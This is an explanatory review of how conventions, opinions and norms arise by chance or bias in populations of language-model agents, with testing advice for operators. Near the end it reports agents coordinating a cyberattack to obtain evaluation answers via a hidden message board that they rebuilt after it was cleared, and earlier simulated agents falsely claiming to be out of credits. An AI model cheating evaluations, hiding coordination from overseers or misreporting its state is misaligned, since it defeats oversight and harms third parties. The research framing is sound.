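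A second experiment suggests that the weight given to recent records is only part of the explanation. The researchers established "sol" in a group and then, for ten turns, gave one, three or five of the ten agents a record whose newest entry was "vel". Groups of both models lost agreement in all 18 runs. Once the false records stopped, every group returned to "sol" and kept it through the last 20 turns. Neutral copying would probably have carried "vel" to fixation in a few of those runs. In runs without intervention, groups of the 14-billion model had never stayed in agreement for the last 20 turns. The established label was always "sol", so this model may keep some labels more reliably than others, as Llama 3.1 kept M but abandoned Q. Repeating the experiment with other labels would test this.

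### When agents meet only those like them

Saab and Abdallah also tested a rule that compared the probabilities agents gave to the ten labels after each turn and paired only agents with similar probabilities. Copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, which always reached agreement under random pairing with memory, never did so in 126 runs under this rule, even though every agent had a partner in every turn. TinyLlama was less affected, reaching agreement in 45 of its 126 runs with memory.

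Once two groups stop meeting, each can keep its own label forever under either neutral or majority copying. Theory for fixed networks doesn't cover how the groups come to stop meeting. In these experiments, a chance difference in early choices removes the contact that would otherwise have erased it, so chance determines both which labels are used and where the boundaries between groups fall. TinyLlama's groups sometimes avoided this split because their preferences converged before the links between them had disappeared.

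In groups that combined four models, pairing by similarity also left some agents without a partner for long periods. The researchers separated the two effects by replaying each run's schedule with random partners.

| Pairing rule | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Similar agents only | 21 of 126 |
| Same participants in each turn, random partners | 31 of 126 |
| Same number of pairs, random participants and partners | 78 of 126 |

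*Mixed groups of four models with a memory of three or ten interactions*

Sharing the interactions more evenly therefore helped more than changing the partners. But equal participation was not enough by itself, since none of 27 runs reached agreement when every agent met a partner in every turn and the program chose the most similar pairs available.

Frequent contact can also fail to produce agreement when the agents come from different models. In one mixed group, eight Qwen and TinyLlama agents settled on "sol", while two agents running Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, settled on "vel". This happened in all nine runs under three pairing rules that kept bringing the two sides together. After meeting an agent with a different label, the Yi agents adopted that label at most 3 per cent of the time. Drift would have produced different labels from run to run and eventually led the whole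 group to share one, so the models' response rules must be responsible for the split. Groups made up only of Yi copies agreed in nearly all runs with memory.

When one option is correct, the same pairing rules also affect how often copies agree on a wrong answer. Saab and Abdallah gave six copies of Qwen2.5-7B 100 multiple-choice questions on which the model was especially uncertain, and let the copies see each other's answers. About a third of the final answers were correct under every pairing rule. With random pairing, all six copies agreed on a wrong answer in 28 per cent of runs and on the right one in 14 per cent. Pairing by similarity lowered these figures to 18 and 8 per cent.

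## Evidence on opinions, norms and deployed agents

Names and letters suit experiments on drift because a model has little reason to prefer one over another. Opinions and values suit them less well because developers train models to favour some of them, and in a large group even a slight preference can decide the outcome. When Tanaka had copies of GPT-4o choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

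Luck can therefore decide a question of values only if the options are almost exactly tied. Suppose that agents move a fifth of the way towards each message. Tanaka's formula then gives a crossover size of ten agents if an undecided agent picks the favoured option 50.5 per cent of the time, and a hundred if it does so 50.05 per cent of the time. If a model picks one policy 60 per cent of the time, even ten copies would practically always settle on that policy.

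### A budget choice with neutral codes

The 2026 workshop version of Tanaka's work, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, concerns near-ties in which several options are defensible and no reward or correct answer favours any of them. Besides the naming games, it tests the same predictions about drift in a setting closer to a real decision, where a prompt has agents choose between city budget plans identified by neutral codes. If the agents agree on a plan, an observer could easily mistake amplified sampling noise for the result of deliberation.

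A test of drift requires neutral codes so that no plan's name favours it. But neutral codes also remove most of what makes a budget a matter of values. An agent that adopts a code because others use it has not come to prefer libraries to road repairs. Agreement on a code can therefore show that drift still occurs with a more realistic prompt, but not that drift can change what a model favours.

A stronger test would describe the plans and assign the codes to them at random in each run, which would separate a preference for a code from a preference for a policy. The experimenter could also move money between libraries and roads until fresh copies chose each plan equally often, before letting groups interact. This would still not guarantee neutrality, because a bias can remain hidden until agents have a history, as it did when Llama 3.1 populations chose M over Q.

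### Built-in opinions and the pull of a partner

Agents that discuss an opinion may come to agree because they influence each other or because the same training biases them toward the same opinion. To separate these two causes, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025, *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*) had two copies of a model discuss statements such as "Pizza is better than sushi" for five rounds. A prompt gave each copy a starting opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement). After every round, the researchers asked each copy for its current opinion and kept the question out of its memory. They used six models and twelve topics, with 25 discussions for each combination of starting opinions.

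They then fitted a model of how far agent i moves in one round:

change in x_i = a(x_j − x_i) + b(T − x_i) + other biases + random variation

Here x_i and x_j are the two agents' opinions, and T is the opinion towards which training pulls the model on this topic. The numbers a and b measure the strength of the partner's pull and of the training's pull, both of which can fade as the discussion goes on. If two copies respond equally strongly to each other, the partner terms cancel in the sum of their movements, so interaction can bring the copies together but cannot move their average. A lasting shift in the average must come from a bias or from accumulated random variation.

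Most pairs made their largest change of opinion in the first round and approached a point close to the opinion the model gave without an assigned starting view. When each of the four influences was considered alone, the pull of training explained the most movement in all six models. On questions with a scientific consensus, training pulled opinions towards it. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's estimated effect was somewhat larger than that of training. But these two models changed their opinions least overall, and pairs of Grok agents hardly came closer together.

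On matters of taste, the pull led closer to the middle of the scale. A pull towards "no preference" has the opposite effect to drift because it corrects chance movements in either direction. Under neutral copying, nothing corrects these movements, so they can accumulate until one side has won.

Some apparent agreement also came from the wording. Copies of several models, most clearly Llama 3.1 8B, tended to agree with both a statement and its negation. A group that endorses both has settled on the word "agree" without sharing an opinion. Rerunning the discussion with the statement negated, rather than unchanged, exposes this bias.

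Brockers and colleagues analyse the average direction of movement and the spread of individual steps. They do not analyse how often identical starts end on opposite sides, so their results do not give the probability that chance decides an opinion. In the fitted model, the pulls fade within a few rounds, but the random variation does not necessarily fade. An opinion might therefore drift over a much longer conversation, though five rounds between two agents are too few to show it.

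### Norms that cost something to keep

Shymanski and colleagues note that a convention can persist through coordination alone, while researchers generally describe norms as conventions backed by the threat of sanctions. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that populations of language models form conventions easily, but that norms require agents that have something at stake and could gain by acting against the group.

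Chassang gives agents such a stake in a simulated farming economy. Barley and hops farmers must trade to make beer, and each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Every agent follows a constitution, a short list of principles that its trading partner can read. A new farm inherits its founder's constitution. Farms that give less away can expand faster, so selection works against sharing from the start.

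One possible defence is a norm whose followers share their beer and refuse to trade with anyone who does not both share and enforce the norm. Chassang models a group of N farms in which such followers meet purely selfish farms, one farm is replaced at a time, and s is the share of beer that followers give away. A single selfish newcomer takes over a group of followers with probability

1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1)

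and a single follower takes over a selfish group with probability

[(1 − s) / (2 − s)]^(N − 1)

With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, a lone selfish farm has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over a sharing group, and a lone sharing farm has a 0.005 per cent chance of taking over a selfish one. Both chances would be 10 per cent under neutral drift, so each way of life is harder to displace than it would be by chance alone, and selfishness is much harder to displace than sharing. If rare changes of principle are equally likely in both directions, the group spends about 512 times as long selfish as sharing.

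Chassang also proves that a more pragmatic norm can do better. Its followers share and enforce only while they are a large enough majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. Under certain conditions, as changes of principle become rare, the group spends at least half its time with everyone following this norm.

The simulations with live agents only partly confirm the theory. Chassang ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 100 farms for 100 rounds, ten times for each starting constitution.

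| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans |
|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% |
| Share, and trade only with those who share | 21.6% |
| Also require partners to enforce the norm | 26.7% |
| Enforce strictly only while sharing is common | 33.0% |

*Averages over ten runs of 100 rounds*

Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. Chance takeovers by single newcomers cannot explain this, because the formula gives them a probability of about two in a billion in a group of 50. A more likely cause is the way agents revise their constitutions. After every round they add useful observations, such as which seeds grow best, and random rewrites replace some of the old principles. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. In genetic terms, this is biased mutation, and it pushes all the farms in the same direction.

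The ten runs differed in how much sharing took place over the whole run. Judging by the published standard errors, a typical run differed from the average by about six percentage points under the strict enforcement norm and about two under plain sharing. This variation does not establish that chance led some groups to settle into sharing and others into selfishness.

Drift has more influence when two behaviours score equally well. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A Moran process then copied players in proportion to their scores. With GPT-4o's standard strategies, cooperative and neutral players earned between 2.99 and 3.00 points per round against each other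 and their own kind, and both earned 1.55 points against aggressive players.

Once the aggressive players have died out, selection has little effect on which of the other two types wins. In a group of twelve that starts evenly split between them, the better one would win only about 51 per cent of the time. Selection may therefore favour cooperation, while the version of it that the group ends up with depends mostly on luck.

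### Shared habits on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote, while humans were meant only to watch. Its agents use different models and have different owners and instructions. One of the first shared behaviours to spread was a joke religion called Crustafarianism, which has its own texts about memory and identity. It could be an arbitrary convention, but Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) caution in *Let There Be Claws* that the public record does not show how much of it came from human prompting.

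The religion also stayed far from fixation. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the word "crustafarian" spread to more than 80 communities and was used by over 521 agents. That was about 0.3 per cent of the platform's more than 170,000 registered agents.

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,136 English-language posts from about the first five days by title into six themes, and found many discussions of agents' identity and consciousness. A few accounts attracted most of the interaction, and agents seldom answered each other. Price and colleagues likewise found that only about one per cent of commenting relationships went both ways. If agents mostly copy those few accounts, drift is much stronger than one would expect from the total number of accounts.

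It is unclear whether deployed agents copy each other much. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that the agents converged on their communities' norms and enforced them. But in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents barely adapted to the partners they interacted with or to community feedback. New phrases kept replacing old ones, and no common vocabulary formed.

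Neutral theory predicts a constant turnover of phrases in a large population with regular innovation. But agents that write about new subjects every day would produce the same turnover even if they never copied each other.

Sorting, in which agents join and stay in communities that already write as they do, may reconcile these findings. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 communities over about 18 weeks, and in 12 of them posts became significantly more alike. Long-staying agents did not grow more similar to each other. But newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined more than those of a randomly chosen one (average similarity 0.47 versus 0.34), and agents whose writing fitted in stayed slightly longer (an average of 3.7 weeks versus 3.4). A community can thus acquire a distinctive style through changes in its membership,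 without any agent adopting a habit from another.

Events outside the forum can have the same effect. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies shared temporal context as another possible explanation for apparent influence. For example, a thousand agents may mention the same news story on the same day because they all read the news, rather than because they influenced one another.

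### Worlds that start alike

Emergence World is a simulated town whose agents can move around, trade, vote and commit crimes. In the paper of the same name, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five of these towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same starting rules, resources and roles. Four towns each used copies of a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
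|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Steady self-government and no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes throughout the run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with all agents dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes |
| All four | 3 | Many votes, with crimes rising quickly and then levelling off |

*One representative run of each town*

The towns used different models, so their very different outcomes are not evidence of luck. The researchers ran each set-up several times and got the same broad outcome each time. By the rerun test, the models' built-in dispositions decided whether a town survived. Luck may still have determined finer details, such as which of many workable laws a town adopted, but we can't tell from the published results, which cover only one run per town.

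A habit shared by ten copies may not have spread between them. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution and committed no crimes, but its agents repeatedly told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down when they still had credits. An audit confirmed 18 such cases. One agent may have copied the false claim from another, or several may have arrived at it independently because they have the same weights. Hiding these messages from some of the agents would help distinguish the two explanations.

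The mixed town provides some evidence that agents' behaviour depends on which other agents they live with. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok town. But the all-Grok town collapsed within days, so the two figures also come from very different circumstances.

### What one history cannot show

Crustafarianism may have spread on Moltbook because a few early posts happened to attract attention, or because language models readily produce religious parody and some such religion was bound to appear. Moltbook has had only one history, so even a complete archive cannot show how often a different joke would have spread instead.

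Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem for people by running separate copies of the same music market. More than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some couldn't see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", each of which began with no downloads, and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

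Different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs downloaded most by people who chose independently rarely did badly, and those they downloaded least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Like first-move preferences in the naming game, the independent group's downloads show what people choose before they can influence each other.

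Parallel histories should be much easier to create for software. An operator could save the state of a forum, start eight copies with new random draws, and count which jokes, words or rules become common in each. All eight would have to receive the same outside news, or no news at all. The Moltbook studies discussed here had no such copies.

With only one history, researchers can still examine how it unfolded. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Evolutionary Forces in Language Change*, used a test from genetics that looks for changes too steady to be drift. If an option's share moves from p₁ at time t₁ to p₂ at time t₂, they calculate

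Y = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p₁(1 − p₁)(t₂ − t₁))

The division adjusts for drift moving a share more when it is near one half and when more time passes. Under drift, the values of Y from successive periods average zero apart from random error. A t-test checks whether their average is further from zero than their scatter would explain.

Suppose the share of agents using "manifest" rises from 50 to 62 per cent in five weeks. If the weekly figures are 50, 52, 55, 57, 60 and 62, the test rejects drift, with a p-value below 0.001. If they are 50, 58, 53, 61, 56 and 62, the p-value is about 0.5, because swings this large could easily produce the same rise by chance.

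Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with competing past-tense forms, such as "dived" and "dove", and rejected drift for six. Failing to reject drift does not prove that drift caused the change, since the data may be too sparse to reveal weak selection. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2020) showed that the results can depend on how researchers group texts into periods.

The test can also wrongly indicate selection when AI agents follow the majority. An option that gains an early lead by luck then grows steadily, even though the other option would have grown just as steadily if it had taken the lead. Repeated runs from the same starting point would reveal this, because the winner would vary. On Moltbook, where dated archives make the test feasible, changes in membership and outside news could also create steady trends.

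### How a convention outlasts a context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A convention that exists only in that text disappears when the text drops out of the window or the copy shuts down. To last longer, the convention must leave a record that later copies read or are trained on.

Stored memories are the most direct route. Agents in Emergence World keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships with others. In Chassang's economy, a farm's only memory between rounds is its constitution, which has room for ten principles, so a norm about sharing takes up space that could hold notes about seeds. The refusal to trade with some partners lasted longer than the sharing it was meant to protect, which shows that a written practice can survive after its original purpose has largely gone.

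Agents can pick up a habit from shared files and message boards without ever meeting the agent that started it. Chassang cites incident reports in which agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken interpretation of their task after reading it on a message board. If many new agents read the same file, an accidental choice in it can spread to all of them at once.

However, a convention can change even when a text survives. Lin and colleagues measured how the typical contexts of words changed on Moltbook from week to week. "Crustafarian" first appeared near terms specific to the joke religion and later near general religious vocabulary. On Reddit, the size of a word's change in one week helped predict its change in the next, with an average correlation of 0.31. On Moltbook the correlation was 0.17, no higher than expected by chance.

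Lin and colleagues suggest that words gain no lasting meaning on Moltbook because conversations do not update the agents' weights or build up a memory across interactions. Researchers studying Moltbook disagree about whether its agents have such a memory. The platform was also only eight weeks old, and a Reddit community had an even lower correlation in its first eight weeks (0.08), although that figure was statistically significant. Lin and colleagues leave open whether persistent memory would make a difference, which could be tested by comparing otherwise identical forums with and without it.

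Training on transcripts could make a convention more durable still, because it would change the model's weights. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of the open model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each of five levels of agreement. The training shifted the opinion that an agent moved towards in discussion, bringing it closer to the views in its training messages. This evidence is only partial, because the messages were not transcripts of agents talking to each other. No experiment yet seems to have followed a chance convention from one generation of a model into the next.

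If such a convention entered the training data, a choice that one generation of models made by chance could become a bias in the next. Suppose that copies of a model settle by chance on the file name "manifest" and use it in thousands of projects. A successor trained on those projects might prefer "manifest" from the start. Its populations would then choose the name in run after run, and the rerun test would correctly find a bias. Only reruns that began with the earlier model could show that the bias had started by chance.

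## What tests of a single model can and cannot show

Suppose an insurer uses 200 copies of a model to process claims. Its policies cover storm damage but not damage from poor maintenance, and the wording does not make clear which applies when heavy rain overflows a blocked gutter. The copies can look up each other's past decisions, so they may soon all classify such claims the same way. The insurer wants to predict which classification that will be, and the obvious first step is to test one copy. It could try to find out three separate things.

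| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which classification does a copy prefer before it has seen any decisions? | Show the claim to many fresh copies |
| How does a copy respond to each possible record of past decisions? | Show copies the claim together with each record |
| Which classification will these 200 copies adopt? | Run the whole population many times |

Tests of fresh copies show only what they prefer before they interact. Fresh copies of Llama 3.1 chose M and Q about equally often, yet populations of them settled on M in all 40 runs. Bin Tareaf found a similar gap in a public-goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do. In human groups, contributions then tend to decline, but they rise if players can pay to punish each other. The models' contributions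 did not decline, and punishment lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

Watching copies interact does not reliably show how they respond, either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when copies of one model fill every seat in a group, an agent that adjusts to the stakes may play exactly like one that follows a fixed rule. Similarly, once all 200 copies classify blocked gutters as storm damage, every record they see is unanimous, so their behaviour no longer shows what they would do with a mixed record. To find out, the experimenter has to create mixed records and test the copies on them.

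### What a full response rule predicts

The simulations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* showed that a full response rule predicts how often each option wins. The 1,365 histories per word pair were manageable only because there were two words and a memory of five interactions. With two words, a memory of ten would give about 1.4 million histories, and ten words with a memory of five would give about 10 billion.

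A practical alternative is to run a few live groups, record which histories occur, and measure how the agents respond to them. Some histories may be rare in a small group and common in a large one, so experimenters need to check the list at the larger size. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) distinguishes the structure of a system, such as which copies can see whose decisions, from the agents' responses. Experimenters can often read the structure from the code, which saves some work, but they have to measure the responses directly.

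A rule measured in one task also may not hold in another. Flint and colleagues caution that biases in their bare coordination game may differ from those in a more natural conversation. The insurer would therefore have to test the model with its own prompt and its own claims.

Even someone who knows a model's response rule exactly may not be able to predict which label will win a particular run. If the rule has label symmetry, "storm" and "maintenance" each have a one in two chance of winning. Further tests on single copies cannot improve the prediction, because the winner depends on random draws that have not happened yet.

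Observing the population once it is running helps predict which behaviour will take over. If 80 per cent of the copies classify gutters as storm damage after a month, that classification has an 80 per cent chance of spreading to all the copies under neutral copying, and is almost certain to do so if the copies follow the majority.

### Measuring a copy in the right context

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested how well measurements of one agent predict a group's behaviour. The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and decided whether to reshare political posts. Resharing was permanent, and the model's willingness to share depended on the post, so the study did not test drift between equal options. It does show what a measurement must include to predict anything about a group.

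The prompt contained a post and the statement that m of the k accounts the agent followed supported it. The agent answered yes or no. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of m, k and post, with k up to 155.

The effect of a given percentage of contacts sharing a post depended strongly on how many contacts the agent had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The agent became more likely than not to share once about 30 per cent of its contacts had shared if it had 20 contacts, and about 10 per cent if it had 152.

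To get from single answers to a cascade, one also has to count how often an agent faces the decision. In this experiment, an agent that had declined got another chance whenever one more of its contacts shared the post. If f(m, k) is the probability of a yes when m of k contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared by then is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

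An agent with a 20 per cent chance of agreeing on each of three occasions ends up sharing 49 per cent of the time.

Baumann and Starnini fed the measured probabilities into simulations and compared them with live populations of 1,000 agents on three kinds of network. The predictions were close, though two of the four posts spread slightly earlier in the live populations than in the simulations.

The predictions failed when the researchers averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. In the network with hubs, 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but their responses made up 94 per cent of the average, because it gave each number of contacts equal weight regardless of how many agents had it. This average predicted that a post would reach most of the network from a few initial sharers. In the live populations, between 6 and 15 per cent of agents had to share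 a post at the start for it to reach half of the network. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the average instead failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents.

The success is less surprising than the failure because these agents had no memory and saw nothing about their contacts except the count, so a measurement that included the count described them completely. The failure shows that a seemingly reasonable test can easily leave out something that matters. There is more to measure when agents have memories, different instructions or access to each other's arguments. The study also covers only one model and one prompt.

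### How many runs are enough

Repeated runs of the whole population avoid the problem of an incomplete list, as long as the test population resembles the real one. The insurer might run its 200 copies five times, find that they choose "storm" every time, and conclude that the model has a bias. But a fair lottery between two options produces five identical outcomes with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

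This does not meet even the usual five per cent threshold. Six identical outcomes do, at 3.1 per cent.

A weaker tendency takes many more runs to detect. If the favoured option's true chance of winning is p, the number of runs that gives an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from one half, at the five per cent level, is about

[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True chance that the favoured option wins | Runs needed |
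|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

*Population runs needed to tell a favoured option from a fair two-way lottery*

If each of the 194 runs lasts 30 rounds and every interaction takes two calls to the model, running 200 copies takes about 2.3 million calls. Baumann and Starnini used a similar number, about two million per post, to measure their response rule. But once a rule has been measured, it can be used to simulate any number of runs with almost no further computation, including runs on other networks if the measurements cover the situations that arise there.

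An operator who will deploy the system only once may care more about a rare outcome than about the exact odds. If "maintenance" never wins in 20 runs, its true chance of winning could still be as high as 14 per cent. Ruling out a chance above one per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300 runs in which it never wins.

### A test sequence

These results suggest an order for testing a system of copies, starting with the cheapest step.

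1. Collect records that the copies are likely to see, including an empty one, and make a mirror image of each by swapping the two options throughout. Check whether the model's choice probabilities swap as well.
2. Run or simulate the population at several sizes, up to the size of the planned deployment.
3. Repeat this with the intended network, and show each copy as many of the others' decisions, in the same form, as it will see in use.
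4. Run the population many times at the planned size, with empty memories and new random draws.
5. Report how many runs each option won, how many ended without agreement, and how uncertain these figures are.

With 200 answers per record, the label swap can detect differences of about 14 percentage points or more. This is enough to detect the largest asymmetry in Llama 3.1, which was about 40 points, but not the small asymmetries that determine outcomes in large groups. Those are easier to find if the developer gives access to the model's probabilities. When the options have meanings, such as "storm" and "maintenance", some asymmetry is likely, and the label swap then measures the bias that the later steps have to account for.

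The size sweep is necessary because a test with a small population can predict the wrong winner, as it did for Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay". *Cooperation Without Adaptation* found another reversal in a game where players contribute to a common fund and risk losing their money if it falls short. When players imitated whoever earned most and the whole population played at one table, the smallest contributor did best and groups succeeded less often. In a larger population with randomly mixed tables, players who contributed exactly their fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. Flint and colleagues warn that current testing may miss risks that appear only at particular population sizes, including intermediate ones.

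An average over runs can hide the most important result, which is that the copies within each run all agree. Suppose all 200 copies classify blocked gutters as storm damage in half of the runs and as poor maintenance in the other half. Each classification then averages 50 per cent, which looks like balanced treatment, but in any actual deployment every customer with a blocked gutter gets the same answer. Counting the runs in which each classification wins reveals this, as does a histogram of the final shares.

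The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, also recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. These tests would combine simulations with observational data, comparison against suitable baselines, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. For conventions, the fair lottery is a natural baseline. Observational data matter because the population may drift after launch, or new copies running a different version of the model may join it.

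### Which conventions are worth testing

Most conventions do not justify this effort. If ten copies all write "manifest" instead of "index", nobody is worse off, and the agreement saves time. One could argue that arbitrary conventions never need testing, because it does not matter which of several equally good options the copies adopt. Flint and colleagues make no claim about which collective outcomes are desirable.

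This argument is correct for the file name, but options that are equally good for the agents may not be equally good for the people they affect. The copies coordinate just as well on "maintenance" as on "storm", but a homeowner with a blocked gutter gets paid under only one of them. The way a few early claims happen to be classified could then determine the outcome for thousands of customers. If human adjusters disagreed, their conflicting decisions might prompt someone to clarify the policy, but copies that agree would produce no such conflicts for anyone to notice.

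Tests on harmless labels cannot replace tests on the real question, because the response may depend on the content. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, agents shared the post about gun rights 82 per cent of the time when they saw one of their three contacts share it. For the other three posts, the figure was at most 23 per cent.

An operator can quickly decide whether to test by asking who would object if the other option had won. If nobody would, the operator can skip the tests or write the name into the instructions. If customers, patients or another team would object, a few hundred runs are worth the small effort.

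### What operators can change

Operators can also change the system so that luck matters less, but a shared bias then tends to matter more. In Tanaka's model, larger groups and longer messages both have this effect. When 20 agents send one label at a time, the option favoured by a weak bias wins 73 per cent of runs. It wins 99 per cent if they send five labels at a time, or if there are 100 agents. This is an improvement if the bias favours the fairer reading of the policy, but otherwise it turns an occasional error into one that happens almost every time.

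If each copy votes without seeing the others' answers and a program counts the votes, the copies can't influence each other, but any bias they share remains. If each copy answers "storm" 52 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 copies will do so 58 per cent of the time, and a majority of 2,501 copies 98 per cent. Small votes also leave decisions partly to luck. If 25 copies vote afresh on every claim, two identical claims will get different decisions nearly half the time, whereas a convention would at least treat them alike.

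Voting also prevents copies from sharing facts. If only one copy has read the inspector's report, the other 24 vote without it. Discussion does not guarantee success either. Groups of people often fail to use what only one member knows, and groups of models may repeat the failure. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests for this by giving important information to only some agents in a group. A compromise is to let copies exchange evidence but hide their verdicts until everyone has voted, though a copy's choice of evidence may still reveal its leaning.

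A tie-breaker from outside the group could be a person, a written rule, a coin toss or a different model. A written rule is best where someone can write one, because people can then challenge the decision. But writing rules takes time, and no one can foresee every problem, such as a blocked gutter. A different model may not share the copies' bias, but it has biases of its own. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the models that monitor agents should differ from them, and ideally come from another model family, because copies are likely to fail in the same way. The same reasoning applies to tie-breakers.

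One agent can also make the decision for all the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the results were worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results for agents that shared a budget. But whatever a single decision-maker happens to choose first may become the rule for everyone, so the group's outcome can depend on one agent's random choice. An operator who appoints a leader should therefore rerun the system with different random draws for the leader, because adding more followers does little to make the outcome predictable.

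Resetting the copies' memories can break a convention that has become fixed by chance, but it also erases useful knowledge and makes the copies coordinate again. A convention that came from a bias will probably return after the reset, while one that arose by chance may be replaced by a different one, so that customers with identical claims get different answers before and after. Each reset is also another run of the experiment if it clears every record of the old convention.

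That condition can be hard to meet. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how the company's agents had coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anderson, the agents used file names in an internal package manager as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without recognizing it, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other. Their shared disposition to cheat may have mattered more than anything they copied from each other.

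A less drastic option is to change what copies see of each other's decisions. Baumann and Starnini point out that a platform can display support as a count, as a percentage or not at all, and that this choice changes how agents respond. The insurer could show each copy the reasons for past decisions without the tally, but it would then have to measure the response again.

### What official bodies and developers do now

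Official and expert reports have called for attention to groups of agents, but mostly in general terms, without specifically proposing tests for conventions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", in a passage that Anderson quotes. Flint and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report 2025, written by 100 experts, drew attention to the complexity of multi-agent systems. An Australian Government report (2026) on the risks of multi-agent systems covers failures in how agents interact and in how organisations govern them.

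Testing has lagged behind these warnings. Shen, Zhu and colleagues write that the vast majority of AI safety research has examined single agents, which leaves open whether agents that are safe alone remain safe when they work as an organisation. In August 2026, Anderson found very few multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

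Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration, the ability to direct other agents to complete a task, among the capabilities tested. A model can be excellent at orchestration and its copies can still settle on an arbitrary or biased rule, so orchestration and the rules that copies settle on need separate tests.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described tests of dangerous capabilities, harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent that writes code or operates a computer. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 covered misuse, influence operations and hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. These tests mainly measure how one agent handles what a user or an attacker gives it. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,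 2026) reviews part of that card's alignment assessment under the heading "The Anti-Swarm", so assessments of the newest models seem to be starting to cover group behaviour.

Developers also study groups of agents in work published outside their system cards. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. *Worse Together* provides three of its four settings as a benchmark, so others can test how well agents coordinate when they act for different users.

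Some researchers go further and treat the choice of model as something that can spread through a population. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and instruct it to take a particular attitude. Each user looks at a random peer and is more likely to copy that peer's choice if the peer's assistant has earned more. When the setting that controls how strongly earnings matter is zero, users copy a peer half the time regardless of earnings, and the assistants' popularity changes by neutral drift, apart from occasional random switches.
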